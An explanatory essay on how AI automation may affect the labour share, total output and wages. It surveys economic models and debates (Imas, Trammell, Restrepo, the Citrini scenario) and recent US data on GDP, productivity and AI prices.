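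People's loyalty to a drink may not predict how they feel about other people. Trammell accepts that viewers will pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers that play far better, and that possibly no amount of effort would produce entertainment people prefer to Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen. But most things people loved for where they came from or who made them, such as champagne and old master paintings, have lost ground to new products that served a similar purpose.

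Hubmer's results fit this view. Machines became cheaper relative to consumer goods and richer people bought more labour-intensive things, both of which should have raised the labour share in Hubmer's model. It fell anyway because technological change kept creating new uses for machines. The 362 kinds of goods in Hubmer's data stay the same throughout, so these uses appear in the model as a rising share of each good's price going to capital. Trammell attributes this rise to new products replacing old ones within each category.

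Economists disagree about how much the labour share has fallen. In a conversation with Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas cited research that finds no fall when the accounting rules are held constant. If that is right, technology has roughly offset, but not outweighed, the two forces that favour workers.

### Where Imas and Trammell disagree

Imas's essay ends with a reply to Trammell's, Trammell answered in a comment beneath it, and the two discussed the question again in Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. Both think that spending could move towards human work when machine-made goods become cheap, and that the labour share could still fall. They also agree that a falling share does not mean falling pay. If the economy grew a hundredfold while the labour share fell from 60% to 6%, workers as a group would earn ten times as much.

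| Question | Imas | Trammell |
|---|---|---|
| Will the labour share go to zero in the long run? | No, it may shrink but will remain substantial | Probably, although it could go either way |
| What do rich people's budgets show? | The direction in which spending moves as others get rich | What people choose from today's products, which will change |
| Why did craftsmen decline? | Most people could afford only the cheap factory version, and this may reverse | New machine-made products kept attracting the money |

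Imas suggested that they were answering different questions, since Trammell was asking about the distant limit and Imas about where spending and jobs go as AI makes goods cheap in rich countries. Trammell disagreed. Advanced AI will also speed up the invention of new products, and Imas's model leaves that out.

Whether spending moves to human work depends on how people's budgets change as they get richer. Imas pointed to billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and art and pay people to cook for them. Trammell replied that the rich have spent more than the poor on such things since the Dark Ages, and that people today are hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet the share spent on human performers is still close to zero. Nobody could have watched someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income and predicted how an American earning $40,000 spends money today.

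This argument seems the stronger one over centuries, because a survey of one year can show how budgets change with income only for the products on sale that year. The argument weakens a forecast for the next decade or two less, since many of today's products will still be on sale then and will be cheaper.

Patel added that billionaires consume only a little of their wealth. Mark Zuckerberg may hire martial-arts instructors, but most of his fortune is in Meta, which spends its money on building data centres. That work needs people for now, but robots may do it later. Imas answered that investors will consume more if abundant machines lower the return on investment, and that industrial magnates have historically spent much of their wealth on libraries and on winning admiration. Trammell thinks a few people who never stop accumulating wealth would be enough to drive the labour share down.

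Imas also rejects performers as the test case, and in the interview uses the example of a doctor. Machines might fill in the forms, call the drug companies and even find the diagnosis. If patients would pay extra for a human to deliver the news and offer support, the doctor's job belongs to the relational sector. Care, education, hospitality and similar work employ nearly 50 million Americans, close to a third of all workers.

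That number overstates people's preference for human work, while the 1.1% for arts and recreation understates it. Families pay nurses and teachers largely because no machine can do the job yet, and some would switch if one could. Trammell expects most passengers to prefer a driverless taxi once it comes with a robot to carry the bags.

Workers who move to a new kind of work may also earn less than they did before. Imas notes that when telephone companies automated their exchanges between 1920 and 1940, the operators who lost their jobs found others, but mostly at lower pay.

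Imas wants surveys that ask people how much they would pay for the same service with and without a human in each part of it, and says economists have no such data. The answers would show how far the relational sector extends today. Imas concedes that if machine-made products multiply quickly enough, and human services do not, the labour share goes to zero even if everyone can have all the human company they want. Surveys about existing services cannot show whether this will happen because, as Patel pointed out, many of the machine-made goods that will compete with human services do not exist yet.

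## A fully automated island: whether automation can shrink total output

If the labour share fell to zero, most people would have no wages to spend, and automation might shrink the whole economy as well as particular sectors. No country has automated everything, so the evidence comes from models, whose results depend heavily on assumptions about spending, saving and competition.

### Fish and coconuts

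Imas explains the idea with a parable from Tom Cunningham, who collects forecasts of how AI will affect growth. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners. The workers catch fish and harvest coconuts with the owners' nets and ladders, and they spend all their wages on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more.

Suppose someone invents nets that catch fish by themselves. The fishers switch to harvesting coconuts, fish becomes cheaper, and the workers may be better off. Then someone invents an automatic coconut harvester. The island has no third industry, so the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners want only 200 and nobody else can pay. If 100 workers each used to eat five fish and five coconuts a day, output falls from 1,200 items a day to 200.

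Imas calls this a demand collapse. Real GDP falls because the islanders get fewer fish and coconuts. The technology writers Jaron Lanier and Martin Ford made similar arguments earlier. Ford reasoned that the people who depend on jobs for income are also the people who buy what businesses sell.

### When spending limits output

Imas turned the parable into a small model to see what it would take for automation to shrink total output. Firms in the model make only what they can sell and leave the machines they don't need idle, whereas in most growth models output is whatever people and machines can make.

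Spending has two parts. Baseline consumption is what people buy whatever their income. The rest depends on how much of each extra dollar of income they spend, which Imas sets at 90 cents for workers and 20 cents for owners. If workers receive 60% of all income, the average is 62 cents. Everything that people spend becomes someone's income, so total output is:

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − fraction of extra income that people spend)

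With baseline consumption of 38, output is 38 ÷ 0.38, or 100. AI then cuts the labour share to 5% and prices by 30%. Baseline consumption rises only to 40, because people already have nearly enough of everything. The average person now spends 23.5 cents of each extra dollar, so output falls to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52, even though the economy could make far more than before.

In this model, cheaper goods raise output and a falling labour share lowers it. If workers earned nothing, output would be baseline consumption divided by 0.8, so keeping output at 100 would require baseline consumption of 80, or 2.1 times the original 38. If cheaper goods raise baseline consumption to 80 or more, output cannot fall below 100, whatever happens to the labour share. For smaller increases, the table shows how low the labour share can go before output drops below 100.

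| Rise in baseline consumption | Output falls if the labour share drops below |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 5% (Imas's example) | 57% |
| 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 6% |
| 111% or more | Output cannot fall |

In Imas's example, output would fall even if the labour share dropped only from 60% to 56%, so the assumption that people are almost satiated matters more than the collapse in wages. A 30% price cut that raises purchases by 5% implies a price elasticity of about 0.14. The elasticity for lighting in Britain around 1950 was about 0.5, although light is a standard example of satiation. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 77% fall in prices would multiply baseline consumption by 2.1, and machines that did all work might well cut prices by more than that.

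The model is also too optimistic because its baseline consumption does not depend on income, so workers keep buying their share after they lose their wages. In reality, someone would have to lend or give them the money. Nobody does so on the island, which is why output falls much further there.

The model also leaves out investment. Normally, people lend the income they don't spend, and firms borrow it to build things. Imas's second version includes investment, which starts at 15% of output, and firms keep $3 of capital for every $1 of yearly output. After the labour share collapses, output can stay at 100 only if investment rises above 50% of output. Falling interest rates would encourage firms to borrow more, but rates cannot fall far below zero, because savers would rather hold cash than pay someone to borrow it. If firms invest only enough to keep their capital in line with their sales,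 falling sales reduce investment as well as consumption, and output settles at about 37.

This outcome depends on firms investing only when they expect more customers for their existing products. Owners with money to spare might instead fund research or new products, which Imas gives as one reason to doubt that output would fall.

### Why firms might not hold back

Firms could foresee such a collapse and automate anyway. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why with a model of firms that compete in one industry.

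Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI does the same task for $30, so a firm saves $70 by switching. The laid-off worker replaces 30% of the lost wage and spends half of any income on the industry's products. The worker's income falls by $70, so the industry loses $35 of sales. If ten firms share the market equally, the firm that automates loses $3.50 of those sales and its rivals lose the other $31.50.

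Each firm therefore automates more than is best for the firms as a group. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also assume that each additional task costs more to automate than the last. With these numbers and very many firms, the industry automates twice as much as would maximize its total profit. A monopolist would bear the whole $35, so it would not automate too much.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income does not solve the problem. It supports the workers, but the firm still saves $70 and loses only $3.50 in sales. A tax on each automated task does work if the tax equals the sales that other firms lose, which here is $31.50.

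Output does not fall in the basic version of this model, because every firm makes the same amount whether people or machines do the work. The lost spending lowers prices and profits instead. The $35 is a loss to one industry but not necessarily to the economy, since owners may spend their gains on other things. It becomes a loss to the whole economy only if they neither spend nor invest the money, as in Imas's model.

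### A larger slice of a smaller economy

Owners might also gain from lower output. Suppose an economy makes 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. The owners can switch to machines that make only 45 but need no workers. Output falls by more than half, but the owners gain 5. If the law gave workers 60% of whatever the economy made, the owners would receive only 18 after the switch, so they would keep the workers.

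Competition normally prevents automation from shrinking total output, because another firm could hire the workers it replaces and sell to them. Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, therefore assumes that one firm is the only seller and employer. It has a fixed stock of machinery, which it can use with workers or with automation that gradually improves. People refuse to work if the wage is too low.

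Barkan's figures imply that output starts at about 100, with 46 going to workers and 54 to the firm and the owners of its machinery. Once automation is good enough, the firm uses all the machinery for automation and lays everyone off. Output falls to about 60, all of which goes to the firm and the owners of the machinery. That is a 40% fall, compared with about 30% in the United States during the Great Depression. If automation then becomes two-thirds more productive, output returns to its old level, and further gains raise it above that level. With some other values, output never falls.

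Barkan later found a smaller fall in a model in which many firms compete. As machinery moves from workers to automation, wages fall and some people stop working. For a while, the economy loses more output from their absence than it gains from better machines, and in one case GDP drops by 8%. GDP starts to rise again once nobody works.

That drop overstates the loss to society, because people stop working when they value their free time more than the wage, and GDP leaves out the value of that time. The workers are still poorer, since they own none of the machinery. The result also depends on the stock of machinery being fixed. If investors could build more, they would have a strong reason to do so as automation became more productive.

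### Lower wages and less saving

Automation could also reduce output over generations by reducing saving. *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, describes an economy that makes two things. Corn stands for mass-produced goods, which need machinery and software. Prayers stand for personal services that only people can provide. Everyone works and saves when young, and lives on those savings when old.

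When software starts to last longer, firms at first want more programmers. But as old code piles up, they need fewer people to write new code. Programmers then compete with other workers for service jobs, so wages fall everywhere. Young people save out of their wages, so when wages fall they save less, and the economy builds less machinery. In one simulation, which Imas summarises, national income rises 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started. Wages fall by 25% and the stock of machinery by 65%.

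*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) shows the mechanism in a simpler economy, where robots make the same good as workers who use ordinary machines. Investors put their money where it earns most, so better robots draw investment away from the machines that workers use, and wages fall.

The table applies their equations to an invented example. Machinery earns a third of the income from ordinary production, young people save a fifth of their income, and all machinery wears out in a generation. A dollar invested in robots yields $2.50 at first, and an invention then raises this to $5.

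| | Income of the young | Capital, from the previous generation's saving | Income of the old | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 100 | 20 | 50 | 150 |
| When better robots arrive | 71 | 20 | 100 | 171 |
| Every later generation | 71 | 14 | 71 | 141 |
| Every later generation, if the old pay 29 to the young | 100 | 20 | 71 | 171 |

Output rises by 14% and then falls to 6% below where it started. People who are old when the invention arrives gain a lot, because they earned higher wages when young and then receive a higher return on their savings. Everyone born later earns less when young.

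Sachs and colleagues show that later generations lose whenever machinery's share of income, divided by labour's share, is larger than the fraction of income that young people save. In this example the ratio is 0.5 and young people save 0.2 of their income, so later generations lose. Young people would have to save more than half their income for the robots to help later generations.

A tax on the capital income of the old prevents the loss. If the revenue replaces the wages each young person lost to automation, saving stays at 20 and output stays at 171. After paying the tax, the old still have 71 instead of 50, so every generation is better off than before the invention.

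These results depend on people saving only out of wages and on the owners of capital spending everything they have. A demand collapse depends on nearly the opposite, that owners spend very little. Owners can support the economy either way, by buying what firms sell or by investing their savings in machinery. Imas notes that wealthier people spend a smaller part of any extra income, which makes a shortage of saving less likely.

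Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when the savings of those who own machines and AI are enough to pay for further automation. After that point, falling wages no longer leave the economy short of investment. They also find that automation can bring the economy closer to that point even while lowering output, if it moves enough income to people who save.

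*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models households that differ in skill and wealth. In the model, automation lowers consumption and capital when a few people own the machines, displaced workers find it hard to retrain, and old equipment quickly becomes obsolete. Automation raises output, consumption and capital when ownership is broader and productivity gains are larger.

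| Model | What falls | Main assumption behind the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Imas, without investment | Output, by 48% | Owners are nearly satiated and their savings pay for nothing |
| Imas, with investment | Output, by 63% | Interest rates cannot fall far enough |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Prices and profits, but not output | Owners do not spend their gains in the industry |
| Barkan, one firm | Output, by 40% at first | Workers have no other employer |
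| Sachs and colleagues | Output, after one generation | Only wages pay for new machinery |

### The 2028 scenario

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) brought the idea of a demand collapse to a large audience in February 2026. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, wrote it as a memo from June 2028 and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In it, American unemployment reaches 10.2% and share prices fall 38% from their peak in October 2026. The labour share drops from 56% in 2024 to 46%, and by the second quarter of 2027 real GDP has fallen for two quarters in a row.

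The cause is a loop that Citrini describes as having no natural brake. Companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies that sell to them lose revenue. Those companies then cut more staff and buy more AI to protect their profits. Citrini uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary consumers.

In one example from the memo, a company used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Of the $30 million it no longer spends on staff, $15 million goes to AI suppliers, and the other $15 million goes to customers as lower prices or to owners as profit. Total spending falls only if these groups together spend and invest less of the $30 million than the laid-off staff did.

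Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, objects that Ghost GDP cannot exist, because every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income for someone. A fall in the labour share from 56% to 46% moves income to the owners of capital, who spend some of it and save the rest. Albrecht also points out that the scenario includes a boom in data-centre construction, which would use much of that saving.

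The definition rules out rising output that nobody buys, but output can still fall. On the island, output, income and spending all equal 200 fish and coconuts after the collapse. With Imas's spending rates, a fall in the labour share from 56% to 46% would cut output by about 15% if cheaper goods did not raise baseline consumption. A 17% rise in baseline consumption would be enough to prevent that cut.

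Other replies dispute the loop itself. Albrecht thinks it leaves out falling prices, which would slow it because cheaper services leave customers with more money to spend elsewhere. *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), from the large trading firm Citadel Securities, adds that if companies replaced workers very quickly, they would bid up the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks. It argues that a collapse would last only if companies adopted AI much faster and replaced nearly all labour with it, computing power expanded without limit, and neither investment nor government spending could make up for the lost wages.

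In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman agrees that workers and investors who lose from AI would spend less, but he expects others to spend more as prices fall. He sees one exception. If the losers had large debts, they might have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He finds no evidence that they do.

Debt is nevertheless a large part of Citrini's scenario, in which software companies default on private loans and well-paid professionals struggle to repay mortgages. Albrecht's accounting argument addresses this part least, because a household that must repay a loan cannot spend that money on something else.

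### Will the owners ever have enough?

A lasting collapse also requires owners to run out of things to buy. Tyler Cowen argues that they wouldn't in *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), because if AI improved very quickly, it would create new products that people badly wanted. He expects people to buy them early, since a dollar spent later, when people already have plenty, would add less to their lives.

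Imas makes a similar point with air conditioning, international travel and video games, which earlier generations never imagined wanting. AI could add life extension or personalised companions to that list. Citadel Securities notes that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would soon work 15 hours a week. Productivity grew about as much as he expected, but people mostly chose to buy more.

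People may never stop wanting status, but this prevents a fall in output only if they pursue it through things that must be produced, such as monuments or rockets, rather than by bidding for a fixed number of beach houses.

These replies make a lasting fall in output unlikely, but they do not show that workers would share in the growth. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a period in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when output per person rose while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named it Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator. A repeat would hurt many people even if GDP did not fall.

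### Restrepo's economy without essential workers

Albrecht argues that people will always be relatively better than AI at something, so there will always be work for them. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what that work would pay in the long run. The paper assumes that computing power grows without limit and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning that machines can do every kind of valuable work given enough computing power.

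Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. The economy can keep growing only by doing more and more bottleneck work, so machines eventually take on all of it. People may keep some of the supplementary work, because using computers for it would be wasteful.

A worker is then worth the computing power it would take to replace them. Suppose replacing each worker takes one unit of computing power, there are 100 workers, and each unit makes one unit of output.

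| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 100 | 0.01% |

Wages stay the same while output grows at nearly the same rate as computing power, and labour's share of income approaches zero. If machines also do scientific research, output grows faster than computing power, but its growth is explosive only if growth in computing power is too. With computing power growing 20% a year and a moderate assumption about how quickly new ideas become harder to find, output would grow 30% a year.

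On Restrepo's figures, this could be a long way off. The world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18, so all the computers together would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The comparison is rough, because AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do a particular job.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If total wages were lower, a group of workers could leave, set up an economy without AI and earn what they used to earn. The proof requires that these workers need nothing except their own skills. If they also needed land, they would have to outbid the AI economy for it.

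By the same argument, the parable of the island assumes, without saying so, that the owners keep the old nets, the beach and the groves to themselves. Otherwise the hundred hungry people could avoid starving by going back to catching fish for one another, as they did before the invention. The collapse therefore depends on who owns the natural resources as well as on what the machines can do.

Restrepo assumes that markets always use every resource to produce as much as possible, so there are always buyers. This assumption rules out a collapse in demand, so the paper does not show that one is impossible. Imas assumes that firms make only what people will pay for. If the owners of computing power always want more goods or more computing power, the economy behaves as Restrepo describes. If they want no more and nobody else has an income, it behaves like the island.

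### What redistribution would cost the owners

Imas thinks output is unlikely to fall, partly because governments would act first. Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* similarly argues that governments know how to deal with a crash if AI causes one. Citrini's scenario assumes they act too slowly, with Congress still arguing in 2028 over payments to displaced workers and a public claim on AI profits.

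Imas favours a public fund that owns part of the country's capital and pays every citizen a dividend, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does with its oil wealth. People could not sell their stakes, so nobody could lose their only income through a scam or an emergency. Dividends would prevent a collapse in demand by giving people money to spend, and would prevent the shortage of capital in *Robots Are Us* by giving them assets to invest. Imas prefers this to taxing AI companies because a tax might discourage investment. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want a tax because it discourages automation, and they find that giving workers shares in their firms reduces excess automation but does not eliminate it.

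In Imas's first example, baseline consumption is 40, and output returns to 100 only if people who spend 90 cents of each extra dollar receive 57% of all income. They get 5% from wages, so the fund would have to provide the other 52%. If cheaper goods raised baseline consumption by half, about 28% would be enough.

The fund would cost the owners surprisingly little. Without it, they receive 95% of an output of 52, which is about 50. With it, they receive 43% of an output of 100, which is 43. Workers' income rises from under 3 to 57. Output is nearly twice as large with the fund, but the owners receive about 7 less, so they have a financial reason to oppose it.

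## Generative AI since 2023: what the output and price figures show

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other content on request. It came into wide use when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans and 37% of American workers were using it by August 2025. So far it has affected output in two ways: companies have spent heavily on the computers that run it and the buildings that house them, and people have begun to use it for work they used to do themselves.

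### Building the machines

American real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is a quarter's growth extended over a full year, so the economy grew by just over 1% in those three months. Quarterly growth is erratic, and it was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The first official figure for 2025 as a whole was 2.2%, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. That is about the average for the 2010s.

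*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculates that computing equipment, software and data centres accounted for half of GDP growth over the year to the second quarter. Computers and software alone accounted for 44%.

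Knightley's two figures leave out imports. When an American company buys $1 million of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million. Statisticians subtract imports because GDP covers only what the country produces, so the purchase adds nothing to American GDP until the servers start running. AI-related goods made up 23% of American imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (Axios, 2026).

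Three Federal Reserve economists, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), estimate in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* how much the buildout adds to growth after imports. They add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts, scaled down because some imports go to consumers. Axios reports their results for two quarters, in percentage points of annual growth.

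| Quarter | GDP growth | AI-related investment | Net imports of computers and parts | AI's net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 0.2% | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

AI-related investment accounted for about a third of growth in early 2026, but in the previous quarter imports had cancelled four-fifths of its contribution. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. That calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations. Soto and colleagues' categories, by contrast, include ordinary office computers and electrical work for factories that have nothing to do with AI.

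It is harder to say how fast the economy would have grown without the boom. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reports a widely known calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman. It removes the boom's categories of spending from GDP, which assumes that the builders, electricity and money would otherwise have gone unused. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that AI projects are taking these resources from other projects. Investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and home building is falling too. If Baker is right, the calculation overstates the boom's contribution to growth. Baker also thinks that AI has raised share prices and so encouraged people to spend more, which the national accounts record as consumer spending. Leaving out that spending understates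 the contribution, and nobody knows which error is larger.

The data-centre boom, however large, is weak evidence for or against the sceptical argument, because building data centres is new work and the sceptics' doubts are about machines taking over old work. Output per hour is better evidence on that question.

### Output per hour

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.4% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The preliminary figure, in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was slightly lower. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore recovered to about its long-run average.

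AI probably did not cause most of the recovery. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) notes that productivity began to rise before most companies had adopted AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far. Soto and colleagues found that productivity has grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, such as finance and information. These trends have been fairly steady over time, so AI does not seem to have widened the gap.

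Other researchers give a wide range of answers.

| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BLS | Output per hour, year to the third quarter of 2026 | Up 2.4% |
| Frey | The same for 2025, without the effect of working people and machines harder | Up 0.2% |
| Mihov | Total factor productivity in early 2026 | Down |
| Furman | AI's contribution to output per hour since 2019 | About 0.5 points in total |
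| MS2Discovery | Contribution of all software to output per hour, 2017–2024 | Half of growth of 2% a year |

*AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) uses a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. The measure removes the rise in output per hour that occurs when staff hurry to meet a rush of orders, even if nobody has found a better way of working.

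Total factor productivity also removes the effect of giving workers more equipment. If owners of equipment earn 40% of income and equipment per hour grows by 3%, output per hour rises by about 1.2% even with no improvement in technology. The two measures can easily diverge in a year when companies are buying computers at record speed. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* finds solid growth in output per hour alongside modest growth in total factor productivity.

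The estimates by Furman and by Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, come from interviews in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article by the Chinese business news service Yicai. By Furman's figures, output per hour rose by about 14% between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2026, and AI accounts for about a thirtieth of the increase.

The highest estimate comes from a talk abstract from MS2Discovery, a research institute at a Canadian university. It uses all software and software research as a sign of AI, including payroll programs and databases, and most of the years it covers came before ChatGPT. It is a good estimate of software's effect on the economy, but at best an upper limit on the effect of generative AI by 2024.

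AI can bring large gains in experiments but only small gains in the economy. If writing code takes a fifth of a programmer's week, AI that doubles the speed of coding frees only a tenth of the week, and testing and meetings then limit further gains. Furman also describes a delay as firms adopt AI. He says some have become less productive because their staff are still working out how to use it, most barely use it, and perhaps one in ten has gained a lot. According to Fortune (2026), a survey of about 750 executives found a similar gap, with reported gains larger than those researchers could find in measures such as revenue.

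Statisticians may also miss some of the gains. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, which goes wrong when prices fall. Suppose a law firm used to draft 100 contracts at $1,000 each, and with AI it drafts 150 at $500. Its output rises by 50%, but its revenue falls from $100,000 to $75,000. If the price index misses the price cut, the statistics will show its output falling by a quarter.

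The BLS figure for the labour share in the nonfarm business sector, 52.7%, fits the worry about workers. It is the lowest since records began in 1947. Over the past year, hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation while output per hour rose 2.4%. But this measure of the labour share has been gradually falling for decades, so AI may not be the cause.

### Cheaper AI, higher spending

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen faster than the price of light ever did. Stanford University's AI Index tracked the price of using the cheapest model that could match the one behind the first ChatGPT on a standard set of exam questions. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a 280-fold drop. The British price of light took from 1800 until about 1940 to fall that far. The research group Epoch AI found that the price of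 reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test.

Prices per token can mislead because a more capable model may need fewer tokens for the same job. If one model costs $1 per million tokens and uses ten million to fix a bug, the fix costs $10. A model that costs $5 per million tokens and uses one million fixes it for $5. Soto and colleagues publish no price series because most pricing is private and posted rates may differ from what companies pay under contract.

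Buyers keep moving to better models instead of paying less for old ones, so their spending has risen. Carollo and colleagues report that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. So far, AI's share of spending has risen as it has become cheaper, as happened with light in the early nineteenth century.

Computing power per dollar improved for years, but the equipment used for AI has recently become more expensive. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has raised the price of memory chips, and Baker reports that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

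### The work that AI does cheaply

Online freelancing showed an effect early, because clients hire by the job and can stop at any time. The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied the platform Upwork after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers in exposed occupations such as copy-editing won about 2% fewer contracts and earned about 5% less a month than other freelancers, so they also earned less per contract. On another large platform, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that the number of advertisements for jobs prone to automation, such as writing and coding, fell 21% relative to manual-intensive ones within eight months. Average pay for the remaining jobs would have had to rise 27% to keep that drop from reducing total spending.

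Spending on these freelancers therefore fell, at least relative to spending on others, while people and machines together surely produced more text. A shop that once paid $100 for one product description can now have AI write hundreds for a few cents.

Translation changed earlier because free machine translation had existed for years. Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions by their use of Google Translate and estimated that by 2023 the country had about 28,000 fewer translation jobs than it would otherwise have had. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in early 2024, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI and 43% said it had reduced their income. Members chose whether to answer, so those who had lost work may be overrepresented. Spending on human written translation has probably fallen, but the total is unclear because industry revenue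 also includes interpreting, subtitling and software.

The combined revenue of Getty Images and Shutterstock, the two largest stock image agencies, gives a rough total for the market. It rose 7%, from about $1.75 billion in 2022 to $1.87 billion in 2024, which only matched inflation. Some of the increase came from Shutterstock's purchase of a rival, Envato, and from selling images to AI developers as training data, so ordinary sales of images to customers probably fell after inflation. On the online marketplace Waikar describes, by contrast, total sales rose when AI images arrived, and only the human sellers did worse.

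| Product | Price or pay | Quantity | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI of a given ability | Down about 280-fold in two years | Up by much more | Up |
| Freelance writing and editing | Down slightly per contract | Fewer contracts, more text | Down for freelancers |
| Translation | Lower incomes for many translators | Fewer jobs than otherwise, more translated text | Probably down for human work; total unclear |
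| Stock images | Not clear | Many more images | About flat after inflation at two agencies; up on one marketplace |

In most of these markets, a cheaper substitute reduced spending on human work without making the product less useful. A translated instruction manual is just as helpful when every manual has a translation. But writing that serves as a signal can lose its usefulness when anyone can produce it. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on the platform Freelancer.com and found that employers used to pay more for workers who visibly tailored their applications to the job. That premium vanished after AI made tailoring effortless. In their simulation of a market where applications reveal nothing, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is the loss of social value that the sceptics describe, and it worsens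 hiring as well as lowering the value of the letters.

### What users would want to be paid

Most people who use AI pay nothing for it, so spending greatly understates what they get from it. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson applied the method behind GDP-B, asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was about $98, which comes to $97 billion for 2024 across 82 million users. The main sellers' American revenue from these products was about $7 billion.

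The $97 billion equals about a third of 1% of GDP. If the value rose from almost nothing over the two years after ChatGPT appeared, it added about 0.17 percentage points a year to welfare growth, more than the 0.05 to 0.11 points estimated for Facebook. Far more people use AI now, and the tools are better, so the value is probably higher today.

The answers have the same weaknesses as those about Facebook. For example, a job applicant who gave up AI while rivals kept it would be at a disadvantage, and the survey counts avoiding that disadvantage as a benefit of AI. If everyone gave up AI, the disadvantage would vanish, and employers could again learn something from applicants' letters.

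### How Acemoglu reached a small number

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu circulated the best-known low forecast of AI's effect. It applies Hulten's theorem to these estimates:

- AI can do or help with 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their share of GDP.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, so AI affects 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI cuts labour costs on these tasks by 27%. Labour is a little over half of their cost, so the total saving is about 14.4%.

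Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a 0.66% rise in total factor productivity over ten years, or under 0.07% a year. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53% because the tasks AI has yet to take on are harder to learn than those in the experiments.

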